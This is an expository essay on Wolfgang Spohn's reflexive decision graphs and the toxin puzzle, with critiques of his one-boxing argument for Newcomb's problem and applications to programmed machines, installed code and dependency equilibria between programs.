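Son-of-CDT takes one box only if its designer could still influence the predictor's information. A person already standing at the boxes has no agent to program, and under CDT she should still take both. The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn defended taking both boxes for decades, starting in 1976, but later decided that this was wrong by CDT's own standards. Spohn (2012), in *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, argues that a causal decision theorist can take one box without any reprogramming, because her decision may be a cause of the prediction. He had come to find it "self-pitying" to excuse two-boxers' smaller winnings by saying that the predictor rewards irrationality.

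Spohn's argument depends on separating the decision from the act that carries it out. The two are hard to tell apart in Newcomb's problem because the agent seems to decide at the moment she reaches for the boxes. Spohn therefore begins with a puzzle in which they are hours apart, where he thinks his case is more convincing.

### Paying someone to intend to drink a toxin

In *The Toxin Puzzle*, Kavka (1983) imagined a billionaire who pays a million dollars for forming an intention. In Spohn's version, the prize is $10,000. One evening, a scientist asks the agent to intend, by midnight, to drink a glass of toxin at noon the next day. The toxin would make her feel awful for a few hours but do no lasting harm. She gets the money if a brain scanner detects the intention, whether or not she drinks the toxin.

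The agent would happily be ill for a few hours to earn $10,000. But by noon the scan is over, and drinking can only make her ill. If she foresees this, she expects not to drink, so she does not really intend to. Kavka's contract rules out the obvious tricks, such as hiring a hypnotist to implant the intention or a hitman to punish her if she does not drink. He concluded that people cannot intend whatever they like, because intentions depend on reasons for acting, and the agent has no reason to drink even though she has an excellent reason to intend to.

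David Gauthier and Edward McClennen had already tried to show that she can rationally do both, by connecting the rationality of forming an intention with that of carrying it out. Mele (1996) criticises their attempts in *Rational Intentions and the Toxin Puzzle*. Spohn's attempt differs in starting from a causal graph.

An ordinary decision graph has two kinds of node. An *act node* stands for something the agent directly controls, and an *event node* for something she can influence only indirectly, if at all. (Spohn calls these action nodes and occurrence nodes.) The toxin story then looks like this:

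```
scan (midnight) ---> reward

drinking (noon) ---> sickness
```

No path leads from drinking to the reward, so CDT recommends leaving the glass alone. But the scientist is paying for the intention to drink, which does not appear in the graph. Spohn therefore adds a third kind of node, the *decision node*, which represents the agent's state of being decided. By this he means the whole complex of beliefs and desires that ends in an intention to act in a certain way. A causal graph that contains such nodes is a *reflexive decision graph*. Many authors use "decision node" for what Spohn calls an act node, and he thinks this has obscured the distinction his argument needs.

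The toxin story has two reflexive graphs, depending on when the agent decides. If she decides only when she is standing in front of the glass, the graph is:

```
scan (midnight) ---> reward

decision (noon) ---> drinking (noon) ---> sickness
```

If she decides before midnight, it is:

```
                              +---> scan (midnight) ---> reward
decision (before midnight) ---+
                              +---> drinking (noon) ---> sickness
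```

Suppose that being ill is as bad for her as losing $500, and let *c* be her probability that the scan found the intention. With the late decision, drinking is worth 10,000*c* − 500 and not drinking is worth 10,000*c*, so she should not drink. With the early decision, her decision affects the scan. If the scanner is right 99% of the time, deciding to drink is worth 0.99 × 10,000 − 500 = $9,400, and deciding not to drink is worth 0.01 × 10,000 = $100. Deciding to drink is better if the scanner is right more than 52.5% of the time.

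The early graph does not include the option of deciding to drink, passing the scan and then pouring the toxin away, though that would be better still. As Spohn understands deciding, someone who has decided also intends to keep to her decision and refuses to reconsider it. She will therefore drink the toxin at noon, or at least try to, since she may be unable to swallow it. If she still thinks at midnight that she might change her mind the next day, she has not decided, and an accurate scanner will detect that.

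Spohn thinks the early graph is correct because the scientist asked for an early decision. Kavka would reply that the agent cannot make one, because she can see that she will have no reason to drink. The graph alone does not refute this, since it assumes that both decisions are available before midnight. It shows that if they are, CDT recommends deciding to drink. An outline of the reflexive approach quoted in *reflexive decision theory is an unsolved problem* also treats the timing as part of the choice, so the agent decides whether to commit herself early or wait.

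### Why decisions belong in the graph

Some of Spohn's reasons for adding decision nodes have nothing to do with toxins or predictors. One of these comes from planning. Someone who has lost his glasses would do best to follow the plan "look in the office if they are in the office, and in the fridge if they are in the fridge", but he cannot follow it because he doesn't know where they are. His acts can depend on the world only through what he has learned, so strictly speaking a plan makes them depend on his state of mind when he acts. To represent the plans that an agent can carry out, the graph needs nodes for those states of mind.

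The other reason is that people predict their own acts. An agent can explain and forecast other people's acts by their beliefs and desires, and she knows more about her own beliefs and desires. A graph without the causes of her acts therefore omits something she knows.

In Spohn's definition, every act node has exactly one direct cause, a decision node, and every decision node causes at least one act. Spohn accepts that a person can decide twice about the same act. A woman may honestly decide to marry a man and two weeks later decide, just as firmly, not to. He defends the limit of one decision per act by saying that the graph represents the agent's own view when she decides. If she already expects to decide again about the same act, she does not regard her present state as a decision.

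Spohn is deliberately permissive in other respects. One decision may settle a whole series of acts, and it may come well before any of them, as when people plan a holiday months ahead. It may also have effects that do not come through the acts. Spohn says his whole argument depends on this last possibility, which the brain scanner illustrates. In a later funding proposal, *Application for a Koselleck Projekt*, he argues that it is also commonplace. Our states of mind affect nature almost only through what we do, but other people also notice them in our speech, gestures and faces, and respond before we have acted.

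### The early decision in Newcomb's problem

In Newcomb's problem the predictor takes the place of the scanner. If the agent decides at the boxes, her decision affects only which boxes she takes. Something else must then explain why the predictor is so often right. Ellery Eells proposed a graph in which some unknown earlier factor influences both the prediction and the decision, and in which CDT and, according to Eells, EDT recommend two boxes. (*Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (2023) sets out his reasoning, which relies on the agent's knowledge of her own beliefs and desires.)

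Spohn asks why the common cause should be unknown. In his graph, it is the decision itself:

```
early decision ---> prediction ---> opaque box ---> payoff
      |                                               ^
      +-----------> choice of boxes ------------------+
```

Spohn's graph has the same shape as the usual graph for Newcomb's problem, in which the agent's earlier state causes both the prediction and the act. But Spohn replaces that state, which the agent merely happens to be in, with a decision, which she can evaluate. If she decides to take one box, she probably causes the predictor to fill it.

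The agent need not have thought about boxes before the predictor made his forecast. Spohn suggests that she was committed to one-boxing all along, just by being rational, and that the predictor noticed her consistent rationality. When somebody explains the game to her, she deliberates and discovers how she was already disposed to choose. Spohn compares this to her belief that there are no polar bears in Africa, which she may have held for years without ever considering the question. He concedes that such a decision sounds strange and may be a weak part of his account, but he insists that it is the only one. The main point critics can dispute is whether an agent facing the boxes could already have decided before the forecast.

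### From a reflexive graph to an ordinary one

If the early graph is right, the recommendation seems obvious, as Spohn says. But the standard rule of CDT compares acts using a graph without decision nodes, so he wants to show that this ordinary graph, properly constructed, also favours one box. He derives it from the reflexive graph by two operations, *reduction* and *truncation*.

Reduction removes a variable and works out how the remaining ones are related. Suppose someone deletes node *C*. All arrows between other nodes stay. She then adds an arrow from *A* to *B* in three cases:

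| Case | Arrows before | Arrows added | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | *A* → *C* → *B* | *A* → *B* | Rain makes roads wet, and wet roads cause accidents. Without the roads, an arrow leads from rain to accidents. |
| Common cause | *A* ← *C* → *B*, with *A* before *B* | *A* → *B* | Low pressure moves a barometer and later brings a storm. Without the pressure, an arrow leads from barometer to storm. |
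| Neighbour | *A* → *D* ← *C* → *B*, with *A* and *D* before *B* | *A* → *B*, besides *D* → *B* | Burglars and earthquakes both set off an alarm, and earthquakes get into the news. Without the earthquake, arrows lead from alarm and burglary to the news. |

The neighbour case is the least intuitive. If the alarm has rung, an earthquake is fairly likely, and so is a news report about one. A burglary would also explain the alarm, so someone who learns that there was one expects the report less. The burglary is therefore evidence about the news even though it does not influence the news, and a graph that omits the earthquake needs an arrow to represent this dependence.

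Spohn states a theorem that justifies these rules. A graph *agrees* with a set of probabilities if, once one knows a variable's direct causes, only its effects carry further information about it, and no smaller set of causes would be enough for this. If the full graph agrees with the agent's probabilities, the graph that agrees with her probabilities for the remaining variables is either the reduced graph or part of it. It is the whole reduced graph if her probabilities are *faithful*, meaning that they contain no independence beyond what the full graph implies. *Dependency Equilibria and the Causal Structure of Decision and Game Situation* (Spohn 2003) contains the proof.

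Spohn then applies the theorem in reverse, from a smaller graph to a larger one. Every graph people use leaves out some variables, so any arrow in it may turn out to be a different relation in a larger graph. An arrow from barometer to storm is correct in a graph with no variable for pressure, although barometers do not cause storms. For Spohn, one variable directly depends on another only relative to a chosen set of variables.

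Truncation deletes every arrow that leads into an act, as Pearl's interventions do. In an onlooker's graph, before truncation, the probability of a whole course of events is the product of each variable's probability given its direct causes. Truncation also removes the factors for the acts from this product.

Spohn takes this to express two principles of CDT: in the model that an agent uses to choose, her acts have no causes, and she assigns them no probabilities. She may well predict what she will do, but she does so after forming an intention, so the prediction cannot help her form it.

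### Why the arrow runs from the choice to the earlier prediction

Applied unchanged, these rules would defeat Spohn's argument. The early decision is a common cause of the prediction and the choice, so deleting it adds an arrow between them. The arrow leads from the prediction to the choice because the prediction came earlier. Truncation then deletes this arrow because it leads into an act. This leaves the usual graph, in which the choice and the prediction are unconnected, and CDT recommends taking two boxes.

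Numbers make the problem easier to see. Suppose an onlooker considers the agent equally likely to decide either way, and the predictor is right 99% of the time. The agent always carries out her decision. Without the decision node, the onlooker's probabilities are:

| | Predicts one box | Predicts both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| **Takes one box** | 0.495 | 0.005 |
| **Takes both boxes** | 0.005 | 0.495 |

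One can write each of these numbers as a product in two ways:

*P*(prediction) × *P*(choice | prediction)

*P*(choice) × *P*(prediction | choice)

The upper product belongs to a graph with an arrow from prediction to choice. Truncation drops its second factor, so the opaque box is full with probability 0.5 whatever the agent does. Taking one box is therefore worth $500,000, and taking both is worth $501,000. The lower product belongs to a graph with an arrow from choice to prediction. Truncation drops *P*(choice) and keeps *P*(prediction | choice), so the opaque box is full with probability 0.99 if the agent takes one box and 0.01 if she takes both. Taking one box is then worth $990,000, and taking both is worth $11,000.

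The table of probabilities is the same for both calculations, so the recommendation depends entirely on which way the arrow points. Spohn therefore changes the rule for the common-cause case. When the deleted node is the decision the agent is now making, the arrow always leads from her act to the decision's other effects, even if they happened earlier. (This also means that the neighbour case cannot arise.) With the changed rule, his early graph reduces to:

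```
choice of boxes ---> prediction ---> opaque box ---> payoff
       |                                               ^
       +-----------------------------------------------+
```

Truncation has nothing to delete here, and the standard rule recommends one box by a margin of $979,000.

The arrow looks like backward causation, which Spohn considers absurd. He calls it a "shadow arrow", which appears in the reduced graph because a common cause has been left out. An arrow in a reduced graph can stand for a direct influence, a chain, a common cause or a neighbour case, and only a common cause is possible here. Restoring the decision node removes the arrow, and all the remaining arrows run forward in time. The shadow arrow also does not imply that the physical act of taking one box affects whether it contains money. If somebody forced the agent's arm towards one box, a full box would be no more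 likely, because the force would have bypassed her decision.

Spohn defends the changed rule by arguing that timing should not matter when the causal structure is the same. The scientist in the toxin puzzle could scan the agent at one o'clock, after the time for drinking, and look for a trace that the decision left in her brain before midnight. The decision would still cause both the drinking and the scan result, and drinking would still have no effect on the result. Under the unmodified rule, the arrow would lead from the drinking to the later scan and survive truncation, so the agent should drink. With a scan at midnight, the arrow would lead from the scan to the drinking and truncation would delete it, so she should not drink. Spohn sees no reason to treat the two scans differently. He thinks one has to draw the arrow from the act each time to keep the information that her decision is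 a common cause of the act and the scan result.

A two-boxer can be just as consistent by performing the operations in the opposite order, so consistency does not quite establish this. If she truncates first, she deletes the arrow from the decision to the act. The decision is then no longer a common cause, so removing it adds no arrow, and CDT recommends taking both boxes and leaving the glass untouched no matter when the scan takes place. Spohn reduces first and then truncates. To justify this order, he must assume that the agent's acts come about only through her decisions, so that comparing acts amounts to comparing ways of being decided.

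On that assumption, one can get the same figures more simply by intervening on the early decision in the reflexive graph, as one would on an installation. This needs only forward arrows, since the decision comes before the prediction. With the shadow arrow, the ordinary graph, which compares acts, gives the same answer.

Spohn also adopts a condition, first stated by Eells, that the agent knows which decision situation she is in at the time of her first decision node, so the reflexive model gives that situation probability 1. This could be circular, because the model is supposed to represent her decision situation and also contains it as a node. Spohn answers that her situation is the ordinary model that remains after reduction and truncation. The reflexive model adds only her belief that she is in that situation and whatever follows from that belief.

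Before computing expected utilities, Spohn removes the agent's certainty about what she has decided, along with everything it implies, including her probabilities for her own acts. Otherwise the calculation would fail. If she were certain that she had decided on one box, she would already know everything about the prediction that she could learn from her act, so the act and the prediction would no longer be correlated for her. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) makes the general point that a common cause explains such a correlation in an agent's own probabilities only if she is uncertain about the cause before she chooses. Spohn's model also needs a probability for a full box given each possible decision, even one she is certain she has not made.

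### Three stories about smoking

Spohn uses three stories about smoking to show that one can draw arrows from acts to earlier events without admitting every correlation that causal decision theorists reject. To compare the stories, suppose that in all three 20% of smokers and 2% of non-smokers get lung cancer, that smoking gives the agent one unit of pleasure, and that cancer takes away 100.

The true story is that smoking causes cancer. Smoking is worth 1 − 20 = −19 and abstaining −2, so she should abstain.

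The second story is the smoking lesion problem, in which smoking is harmless, with a gene in place of the lesion:

```
gene ---> desire ---> smoking
  |
  +-----> cancer
```

The desire is the decision node. Deleting it is a chain case, so it adds an arrow from the gene to smoking, which truncation then removes. The desire affects only smoking, so the modified rule adds no other arrow. Let *k* be her probability of getting cancer. Smoking is worth 1 − 100*k* and abstaining is worth −100*k*, so she should smoke. Spohn agrees with other causal decision theorists that there is no point in abstaining, even though smokers in this story get cancer ten times as often as non-smokers.

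In Spohn's third story, smoking is harmless again, but the desire to smoke causes cancer by some route that does not involve smoking:

```
desire ---> smoking
  |
  +-------> cancer
```

Now the desire is a common cause. Deleting it leaves an arrow from smoking to cancer, and the values are −19 and −2, as they would be if cigarettes were poisonous. Spohn says a rational person in this story will not smoke or even have the desire to.

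The statistics are identical in all three stories, but a correlation counts as a reason for acting when it comes from the agent's own decision and not when it comes from a cause of that decision, such as a gene. Likewise, if a predictor forecasts her choice from her genes alone, her decision has no influence on him, and Spohn's method recommends taking both boxes.

Spohn's treatment of the desire to smoke is open to question. People usually cannot get rid of a craving by deciding not to smoke. If the craving stays whatever the agent decides, it belongs among the causes of her decision, where the gene was, and she loses a unit of pleasure by abstaining and gains nothing. Spohn avoids this result by counting desires as part of the decision node, so that she also settles what she wants when she chooses rationally. His advice depends on that assumption. In the case of the boxes, he needs the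 weaker assumption that the predictor detects her intention, whatever she may crave.

### Whether this is still causal decision theory

Spohn insists that he remains a causal decision theorist, even though an arrow from an act to an earlier event is what one would expect from EDT, and EDT produces the same figures of $990,000 and $11,000. He denies that taking two boxes can be part of the definition of CDT, since philosophers classify Eells's theory as evidential although it recommends two boxes. He thinks the two theories differ over whether purely evidential correlations matter in general, and he holds that they don't, as his advice to the person with the smoker's gene shows. He makes an exception only when the agent's own intention is the common cause, and the reflexive graph behind that exception contains only ordinary causal arrows.

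Spohn also keeps the two principles about acts, since the choice of boxes has no causes and no probability in the reduced graph. Another principle he regards as characteristic of CDT is that whatever does not causally depend on an act is probabilistically independent of it. The reduced graph satisfies this too, but only because Spohn counts the shadow arrow as causal dependence relative to the variables that remain. Someone who thinks causal dependence is a fact about the world, not relative to a list of variables, will say that the prediction does not depend on the choice and that Spohn has broken the principle.

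Spohn's claim is easier to defend once the agent's options are specified. Reaching for one box cannot influence the prediction, so if that is her option, CDT recommends taking both. If her option is instead to be decided on one box from early on, it affects the prediction, and CDT recommends it for the same reason that a designer installs a one-boxing program before the predictor reads it. Spohn keeps CDT's way of evaluating options but treats being decided early as an option the agent has. Most two-boxers would deny that somebody already standing at the boxes still has it.

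Spohn has wanted to apply the idea well beyond Newcomb's problem. His 2003 paper, an earlier version of the argument, extends it to cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. Game theorists usually assume that players who cannot influence each other's acts must also regard those acts as probabilistically independent. Spohn calls this a fallacy, because the acts may have a common cause in the players' entangled states of mind. He therefore proposes the *dependency equilibrium*, in which each player maximises expected utility given probabilities that allow such a dependence. Mutual cooperation in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma is one such equilibrium.

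Whether the correlation between the players' decisions counts depends on how their minds became entangled. If Ada's decision shows in her face and Boris responds to it, her decision causes the correlation, so it counts under the rule from the smoking stories. In the earlier example, their programs matched only because the two designers had learned to reason in the same way. That shared way of reasoning is a common cause of both decisions, like the smoker's gene, so under the 2012 rule Ada has no reason to write a cooperating program.

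### Plans with several decisions

The graphs for the toxin and for the boxes each contain one decision and one act. Removing the decision node leaves an ordinary problem, which the standard rule of maximising expected utility can solve. Most plans involve a series of decisions, and in 2012 Spohn wrote of the correct general rule for these, "I don't know, and I think nobody knows."

Spohn could describe part of it, starting at the last decision node, where the standard rule applies because no further decisions remain. One can then go back to the node before it, take the later choice as given, and continue back to the present. Economists call this procedure *sophisticated choice*. Spohn's version is somewhat more general because a single decision may settle several acts at once. This brings in an element of *resolute choice*, where the agent forms a plan and keeps to it.

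The difficulty is that the agent's beliefs and desires may change over time. Sophisticated choice treats each future self as a separate person whose choices the present self can only anticipate. Spohn finds this strange, because people try to combine their different points of view into one and regard some as better than others. Learning usually improves a person's point of view, while forgetting or addiction makes it worse. An agent who expects to become addicted should not give her future preferences the same authority as her present ones.

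In *Reflective choice*, Spohn (2025) proposes a rule for situations in which an agent's beliefs or desires may change. The agent assesses how favourable each possible change would be, and the rule specifies how this second-order assessment should affect her present choice. The assessment is subjective, so two agents with the same beliefs and desires today may plan differently because they disagree about which of their future selves to trust.

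## Does Spohn's model fit Newcomb's problem, and does it fit a programmed machine?

In Spohn's graph, taking one box is the better choice because the agent's decision comes before the forecast and is one of its causes. But in Newcomb's problem, the agent usually first hears of the game after the boxes have been filled. A machine's program exists before a predictor reads it, so the graph may describe machines better than people.

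### Whether the agent had already decided

In the toxin puzzle, the scientist asks for a decision by midnight. Nobody asks Newcomb's agent for one until she is standing at the boxes, so she seems able to decide only then. Spohn raises this objection himself and calls this the misleading part of the story. He trusts that readers who observe themselves will find that reflection often reveals a decision they had already made.

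A definition in Spohn's 2003 paper makes this less strange. He equates intending an act with being in a decision situation in which that act is optimal, that is, with having beliefs and desires that favour it. He also ignores the time reasoning takes, so he assumes that anyone in such a situation automatically knows which act is best. On this definition, an agent could intend to take only one box for years without ever thinking about it.

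However, beliefs that favour taking one box must include some about the predictor and the boxes, and the agent has none until somebody explains the game. Spohn compares her commitment to a long-held belief that there are no polar bears in Africa, but anyone with that belief already knows enough about polar bears to say whether any live there. Before the agent hears the rules, she has at most a general way of thinking that will lead her to take one box once she knows them.

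Spohn's change of mind illustrates a further difficulty. He defended two-boxing for decades, so a predictor who studied him in 1990 would have left the opaque box empty. If he had faced those boxes after changing his mind, his new decision would have come too late to affect the forecast, and by his own method he should have taken both. The argument therefore seems to help nobody at the boxes, because people who were committed to one box before the forecast will take it anyway, and people who were committed to two can no longer change the forecast. Spohn can answer that he is explaining which commitment is rational, even if the explanation comes too late to be useful.

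An agent who is unsure when she decided might average over the possibilities. Let *h* be her probability that the predictor could read her present decision. With a 99% accurate predictor, one-boxing gains an expected $979,000 if he could and loses $1,000 if he could not, so it is better on average if *h* exceeds 1/980. A two-boxer will reject this calculation, because she has nothing left to choose if she decided before the forecast, and the forecast doesn't depend on her choice if she is still choosing. The average is relevant only if having decided early is still an option for her.

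### Eells's hidden factor

Ellery Eells explained the predictor's success by an unknown earlier factor:

```
hidden factor ---> prediction ---> opaque box ------> payoff
      |                                                 ^
      +----------> decision ---> choice of boxes -------+
```

Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, quotes Eells's assumption that the hidden factor can affect a rational agent's act only by giving her beliefs and desires that make the act look best. Eells also assumed that she knows her own beliefs and desires. Once she takes them into account, she learns nothing more from her act about the hidden factor or the prediction. Statisticians say her self-knowledge *screens off* the act from the prediction.

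Suppose there are two equally common types of people, and that 99% of the first type decide to take one box while 99% of the second type decide to take both. The predictor always identifies the type correctly and fills the box only for the first type. An onlooker who sees somebody take one box should be 99% confident that it is full.

By contrast, an agent who knows that she has decided to take both boxes already puts the probability of a full box at 1%. If her hand slipped and she took only one box, that would be no evidence about her type, so the probability would stay at 1%. So even by EDT's formula, taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more than taking one. The same is true if she has decided to take only one box.

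CDT recommends two boxes in this graph even without self-knowledge, because neither the decision nor the act influences the hidden factor. EDT recommends two boxes only if the screening off is almost complete. It recommends one box whenever taking one box instead of two raises the agent's probability of a full box by more than 0.1 percentage points. In the example, an onlooker's probability of a full box differs by 98 points between the two acts, so self-knowledge has to remove about 99.9% of that difference.

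It is unclear whether deliberation gives the agent that much self-knowledge. Huttegger objects that Eells's basic argument leaves open where the relevant beliefs and desires come from, and whether they are the ones the agent starts deliberation with or the ones she ends with. Richard Jeffrey, who developed EDT, thought the final ones count. But Skyrms showed that even under Eells's and Jeffrey's assumptions, deliberation does not reliably make the two theories agree. Huttegger drops one of these assumptions and finds plausible models of deliberation in which the theories do agree. In his account, they conflict only when the agent expects not to be fully effective in carrying out her choices.

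Self-knowledge has the same effect in Spohn's graph, as Spohn accepts, even though the predictor there reads the decision itself. The two graphs therefore give different advice only to an agent who evaluates her decision:

| What the agent evaluates | Predictor reads a cause of her decision (Eells) | Predictor reads her decision (Spohn) |
|---|---|---|
| Her act, given that she knows her decision | Both boxes | Both boxes |
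| Her decision | Both boxes | One box |

Newcomb's story doesn't specify the predictor's method, so the story fits either column. Spohn suggests that the predictor observes the agent's "consistent and continuous rationality". But she had this trait before she heard of the game, and it leads to her decision, so it looks like Eells's hidden factor or the smoker's gene in Spohn's own example. Spohn's graph fits only if her rationality already counts as part of her decision about the boxes.

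### Whether the backward arrow is evidential reasoning

The philosopher Roland Poellinger agrees with Spohn that the agent should take one box but rejects his argument for it. He replied to Spohn in *Unboxing the Concepts in Newcomb's Paradox* (2013) and gave a detailed critique in his dissertation, where he objects that Spohn adds a predisposition to Nozick's story and turns deciding into discovering an inclination that was already fixed.

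Poellinger also asks what the arrow from the choice to the earlier prediction means in Spohn's reduced graph. Spohn explains it as the trace of a common cause, the agent's decision. But her decision node represents her whole view of her situation, including the reduced graph, so explaining the arrow by the decision leads back to the same arrow. Poellinger sees an infinite regress in this. If the arrow instead stands for some obscure past state that she has to accept, she cannot ask what would happen if she changed that state. She can only infer it from her act, and Spohn's proposal is then "constrained to stay within evidential reasoning".

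If the agent can control her decision, Spohn's answer is that she can leave the arrow out and evaluate the early decision by its ordinary effects. This gives the same advice and avoids the regress.

If she can only discover her decision, however, Poellinger's charge is justified. Taking one box is then just good news about a commitment she already had. This weakens Spohn's defence as a whole, because he answers the early-decision objection by saying that she discovers her commitment, but answers the charge of evidential reasoning by treating that commitment as something she chooses.

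According to Huttegger, the philosopher James Joyce requires a fully rational decision to use all available information. An agent who follows this rule at the end of her deliberation would include what she knows about her own decision, and could then choose both boxes even under EDT. Spohn avoids this result by removing that knowledge before calculating expected utilities.

Poellinger replaces the early decision with a new kind of link:

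```
decision ---> choice of boxes ----------------> payoff
                     |                             ^
               (one-to-one link)                   |
                     |                             |
                prediction ---> filling of boxes --+
```

Spohn calls the vertical link an *epistemic contour*. It has no direction and connects two variables that determine each other without either causing the other. In one of his examples, it connects lightning with an electrical discharge in the atmosphere, which are the same event under two descriptions. An intervention on the choice deletes the arrow from the decision but leaves the contour in place, so the prediction changes with the choice. The agent should therefore take one box.

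This is closer to Nozick's story, but it assumes that the prediction and the choice are no more separate than lightning and its electrical discharge. Two-boxers deny this, since the prediction happened last week and the choice happens today. Poellinger admits that his interpretation would not hold up as physics, but defends it as an account of how people think about prediction. The interpretation also requires a one-to-one link between prediction and choice, so it doesn't fit a predictor who is wrong one time in a hundred.

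### Whether an early decision can bind

Even if the agent decides early, critics doubt that her decision can last until she acts. When she reaches the boxes, she still has to choose whether to follow through, and they think her earlier resolution has no more force than a friend's advice. If it could make her take one box, she would be acting as if hypnotized rather than deciding at that point. They say Spohn has shown what CDT recommends to people who can commit themselves, but hasn't shown that anyone can.

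Spohn answers that if an agent expects to reconsider a matter, then from her own point of view she has not yet decided it. He accepts that keeping to a decision takes what game theorists call *committing power*, and that people have a limited amount. Ulysses would have needed a superhuman amount to resist the Sirens, so he was right to have himself tied to the mast. Drinking the toxin takes some courage, but Spohn claims that Newcomb's problem requires no committing power at all.

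Spohn also appeals to ordinary plans, noting that he often goes to bed with a plan and simply carries it out the next morning. But most such plans still look sensible in the morning, whereas the agent at the boxes sees $1,000 that she could take without losing anything. So ordinary plans show that people can keep to a decision, but not that they can do so when keeping to it seems pointless.

A programmer can give a machine this ability by storing a decision in its memory and adding an instruction to check there before calculating anything. If the memory contains a decision for the present situation, the machine carries it out. Otherwise, it applies CDT. The machine is not tempted to reconsider, and it will keep to the decision as long as nobody changes the memory or the instruction.

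A reliable commitment does not make one-boxing the better choice unless the stored decision also affects the forecast. If the predictor reads the machine's general decision procedure but not its memory, his forecast is the same whatever the memory contains, and CDT recommends storing "take both boxes".

### Installed code as a decision node

Spohn wrote about people. Applying his graph to machines is an inference from his definitions, not a claim he makes.

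A decision node has to come before the act and cause it, and in Newcomb's problem it must also affect the predictor. An installed program can do both. In the toxin puzzle, Spohn calls the brain scanner the fantastic part of the story, but anyone with access to a machine's files can read its program. The graph is then:

```
installed program ---> predictor's reading ---> opaque box ---> payoff
        |                                                         ^
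        +------------> choice of boxes ---------------------------+
```

One-boxing follows from this graph only because the predictor's reading comes after the program in the causal order. If he uses an older version of the code, the graph becomes Eells's, with the old code as the hidden factor:

```
old code ---> predictor's reading ---> opaque box ----------> payoff
    |                                                           ^
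    +-------> installed program ---> choice of boxes -----------+
```

The installer's cutoff, which separates predictions that an installation can influence from those it cannot, is therefore also the line between Spohn's graph and Eells's:

| Source of the forecast | Role of the installed program | Better program, for a 99% accurate predictor |
|---|---|---|
| The installed program | Common cause of forecast and choice | One box, by $979,000 |
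| Old code that led to the installed program | Cause of the choice only | Both boxes, by $1,000 |

In Newcomb's problem, there may be no clear answer to whether a person's general trait is part of their decision or a cause of it. We can usually settle this for a machine, because its files are dated and we can establish which version the predictor read.

The machine's code does not correspond to the decision node when the machine responds to what it sees. Spohn requires an act to have exactly one direct cause, the agent's decision. With transparent boxes, the choice depends on both the program and the visible money, so in Spohn's graph the observation has to influence a later decision node, which then causes the choice. The predictor has already filled the boxes by then, so the machine's decision can't affect him, and maximising expected utility at that node means taking both boxes.

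A designer does not have this difficulty with transparent boxes or blackmail, because she can install the whole rule in advance. Spohn's model could be adapted by treating executing a whole rule as a single act, which the machine decides on before it sees anything. The machine would then choose among policies, as a designer does.

### Whether the programmer or the program decides

So far the decision node has represented the program, but the programmer also makes a decision. If she is the agent, her act is installing the program, and whenever the predictor reads that program, ordinary CDT is enough to recommend one that one-boxes.

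Spohn's model still changes the advice when the predictor reads the programmer herself. In the earlier example, she publishes a one-boxing design on Monday and the predictor fills the boxes on Tuesday, so she should load a two-boxing program on Wednesday. In a variant, the predictor also reads her actual decision about what to load on Monday, perhaps from her face, and such readings are 99% accurate. In Spohn's graph, her decision causes both the forecast and the loading, so deciding on the one-boxing program is worth $979,000 more than deciding on the two-boxing one.

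For such predictors, the cutoff moves back from the installation to the designer's decision. The objection about commitment then applies again, because the designer is a person and can change her mind on Wednesday. If she expects to decide again then, Monday's plan was not a decision in Spohn's sense, and the original advice stands.

Now suppose that the program is the agent. Spohn's idea that deliberation reveals a standing commitment is literally true of a deterministic program, though it sounds odd when applied to people. For any given inputs, the code already determines the answer, and running it shows what that answer is. A predictor with the code can find the answer in advance, whether the program looks it up in a table or works it out at the boxes.

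A machine that follows ordinary CDT has therefore been set to take both boxes since its installation, so a predictor who reads its code leaves the opaque box empty. If its program instead applies Spohn's graph to its own code, the machine takes only the opaque box when facing this predictor and gets the million. It still takes both boxes if the predictor relied on older code. With opaque boxes, this machine behaves like Son-of-CDT and has the same cutoff.

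A two-boxer will repeat Poellinger's complaint about discovering, since the machine did not choose its code and nothing it calculates at the boxes changes what the predictor read. Evaluating its decision as if it could still set its earlier state resembles LDT, under which an agent chooses as if setting its algorithm's output everywhere. Spohn's version is narrower because it counts only the effects of the machine's own physical state, so it would exclude an identical program that somebody else wrote independently.

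The two answers also differ on successor programs. If each new program treats its own installation as the start of its decision, the cutoff moves forward with each replacement. Son-of-CDT keeps the original cutoff, which requires the first designer to write the cutoff date into the code.

### Dependency equilibria and cooperation between programs

Spohn proposed dependency equilibria in 2003 to explain cooperation in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, and returned to them in *Dependency Equilibria* (2007). Spohn, Radzvilas and Rothfus later developed the theory for games with any number of players, in a paper with the same title.

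Because the players' choices may be correlated, each player uses probabilities conditional on her own choice. For two players, the condition is

Σ<sub>b</sub> *p*(*b* | *a*) × *u*(*a*, *b*) ≥ Σ<sub>b</sub> *p*(*b* | *a*′) × *u*(*a*′, *b*)

for every act *a* that the player may choose in the equilibrium and every alternative *a*′. Here *b* runs over the other player's acts, *u* is the first player's utility, and *p* gives the probabilities that both players share. The same condition must hold for the other player.

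With the earlier payoffs, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. For either player, let *x* be the probability that the other cooperates if she cooperates, and *y* the probability that the other cooperates if she defects. Cooperating has an expected payoff of 2*x*, and defecting has an expected payoff of 3*y* + (1 − *y*) = 2*y* + 1, so cooperating is better if *x* − *y* exceeds 1/2. If both players are certain to cooperate, *x* is 1, and neither can do better by defecting as long as *y* is at most 1/2.

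Since she is certain to cooperate, *y* is conditional on an event with probability zero, and the usual formula for conditional probability would divide by zero. Spohn and colleagues solve this with a series of cases in which every act has positive probability and the probability of defection shrinks towards zero. Mutual defection is also a dependency equilibrium by the same test, so the concept allows players to cooperate without requiring it.

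Critics call such reasoning magical thinking, because a player seems to believe that her act influences the other's. Spohn and colleagues reply that the correlation can come from a common cause. For example, two criminals who have long worked together have had time to influence each other's thinking, so their beliefs can stay correlated after the police separate them.

A dependency equilibrium is defined without reference to the source of the correlation. Ada and Boris, the designers who learned to reason alike, can therefore cooperate in one if each believes that the other's program will probably match their own. Spohn's 2012 rule for individual decisions gives them no reason to cooperate. Poellinger's account does recommend cooperation in such a case, since Poellinger suggests treating two prisoners' like-mindedness as an epistemic contour, so that each player's choice determines the other's.

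For copies of an installed program, Spohn's rule gives the same result as the installer's calculation. It recommends defecting against copies made before the installation and cooperating with copies made after it, because with the later copies one decision node causes both players' acts.

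## When the agent might be the predictor's simulation

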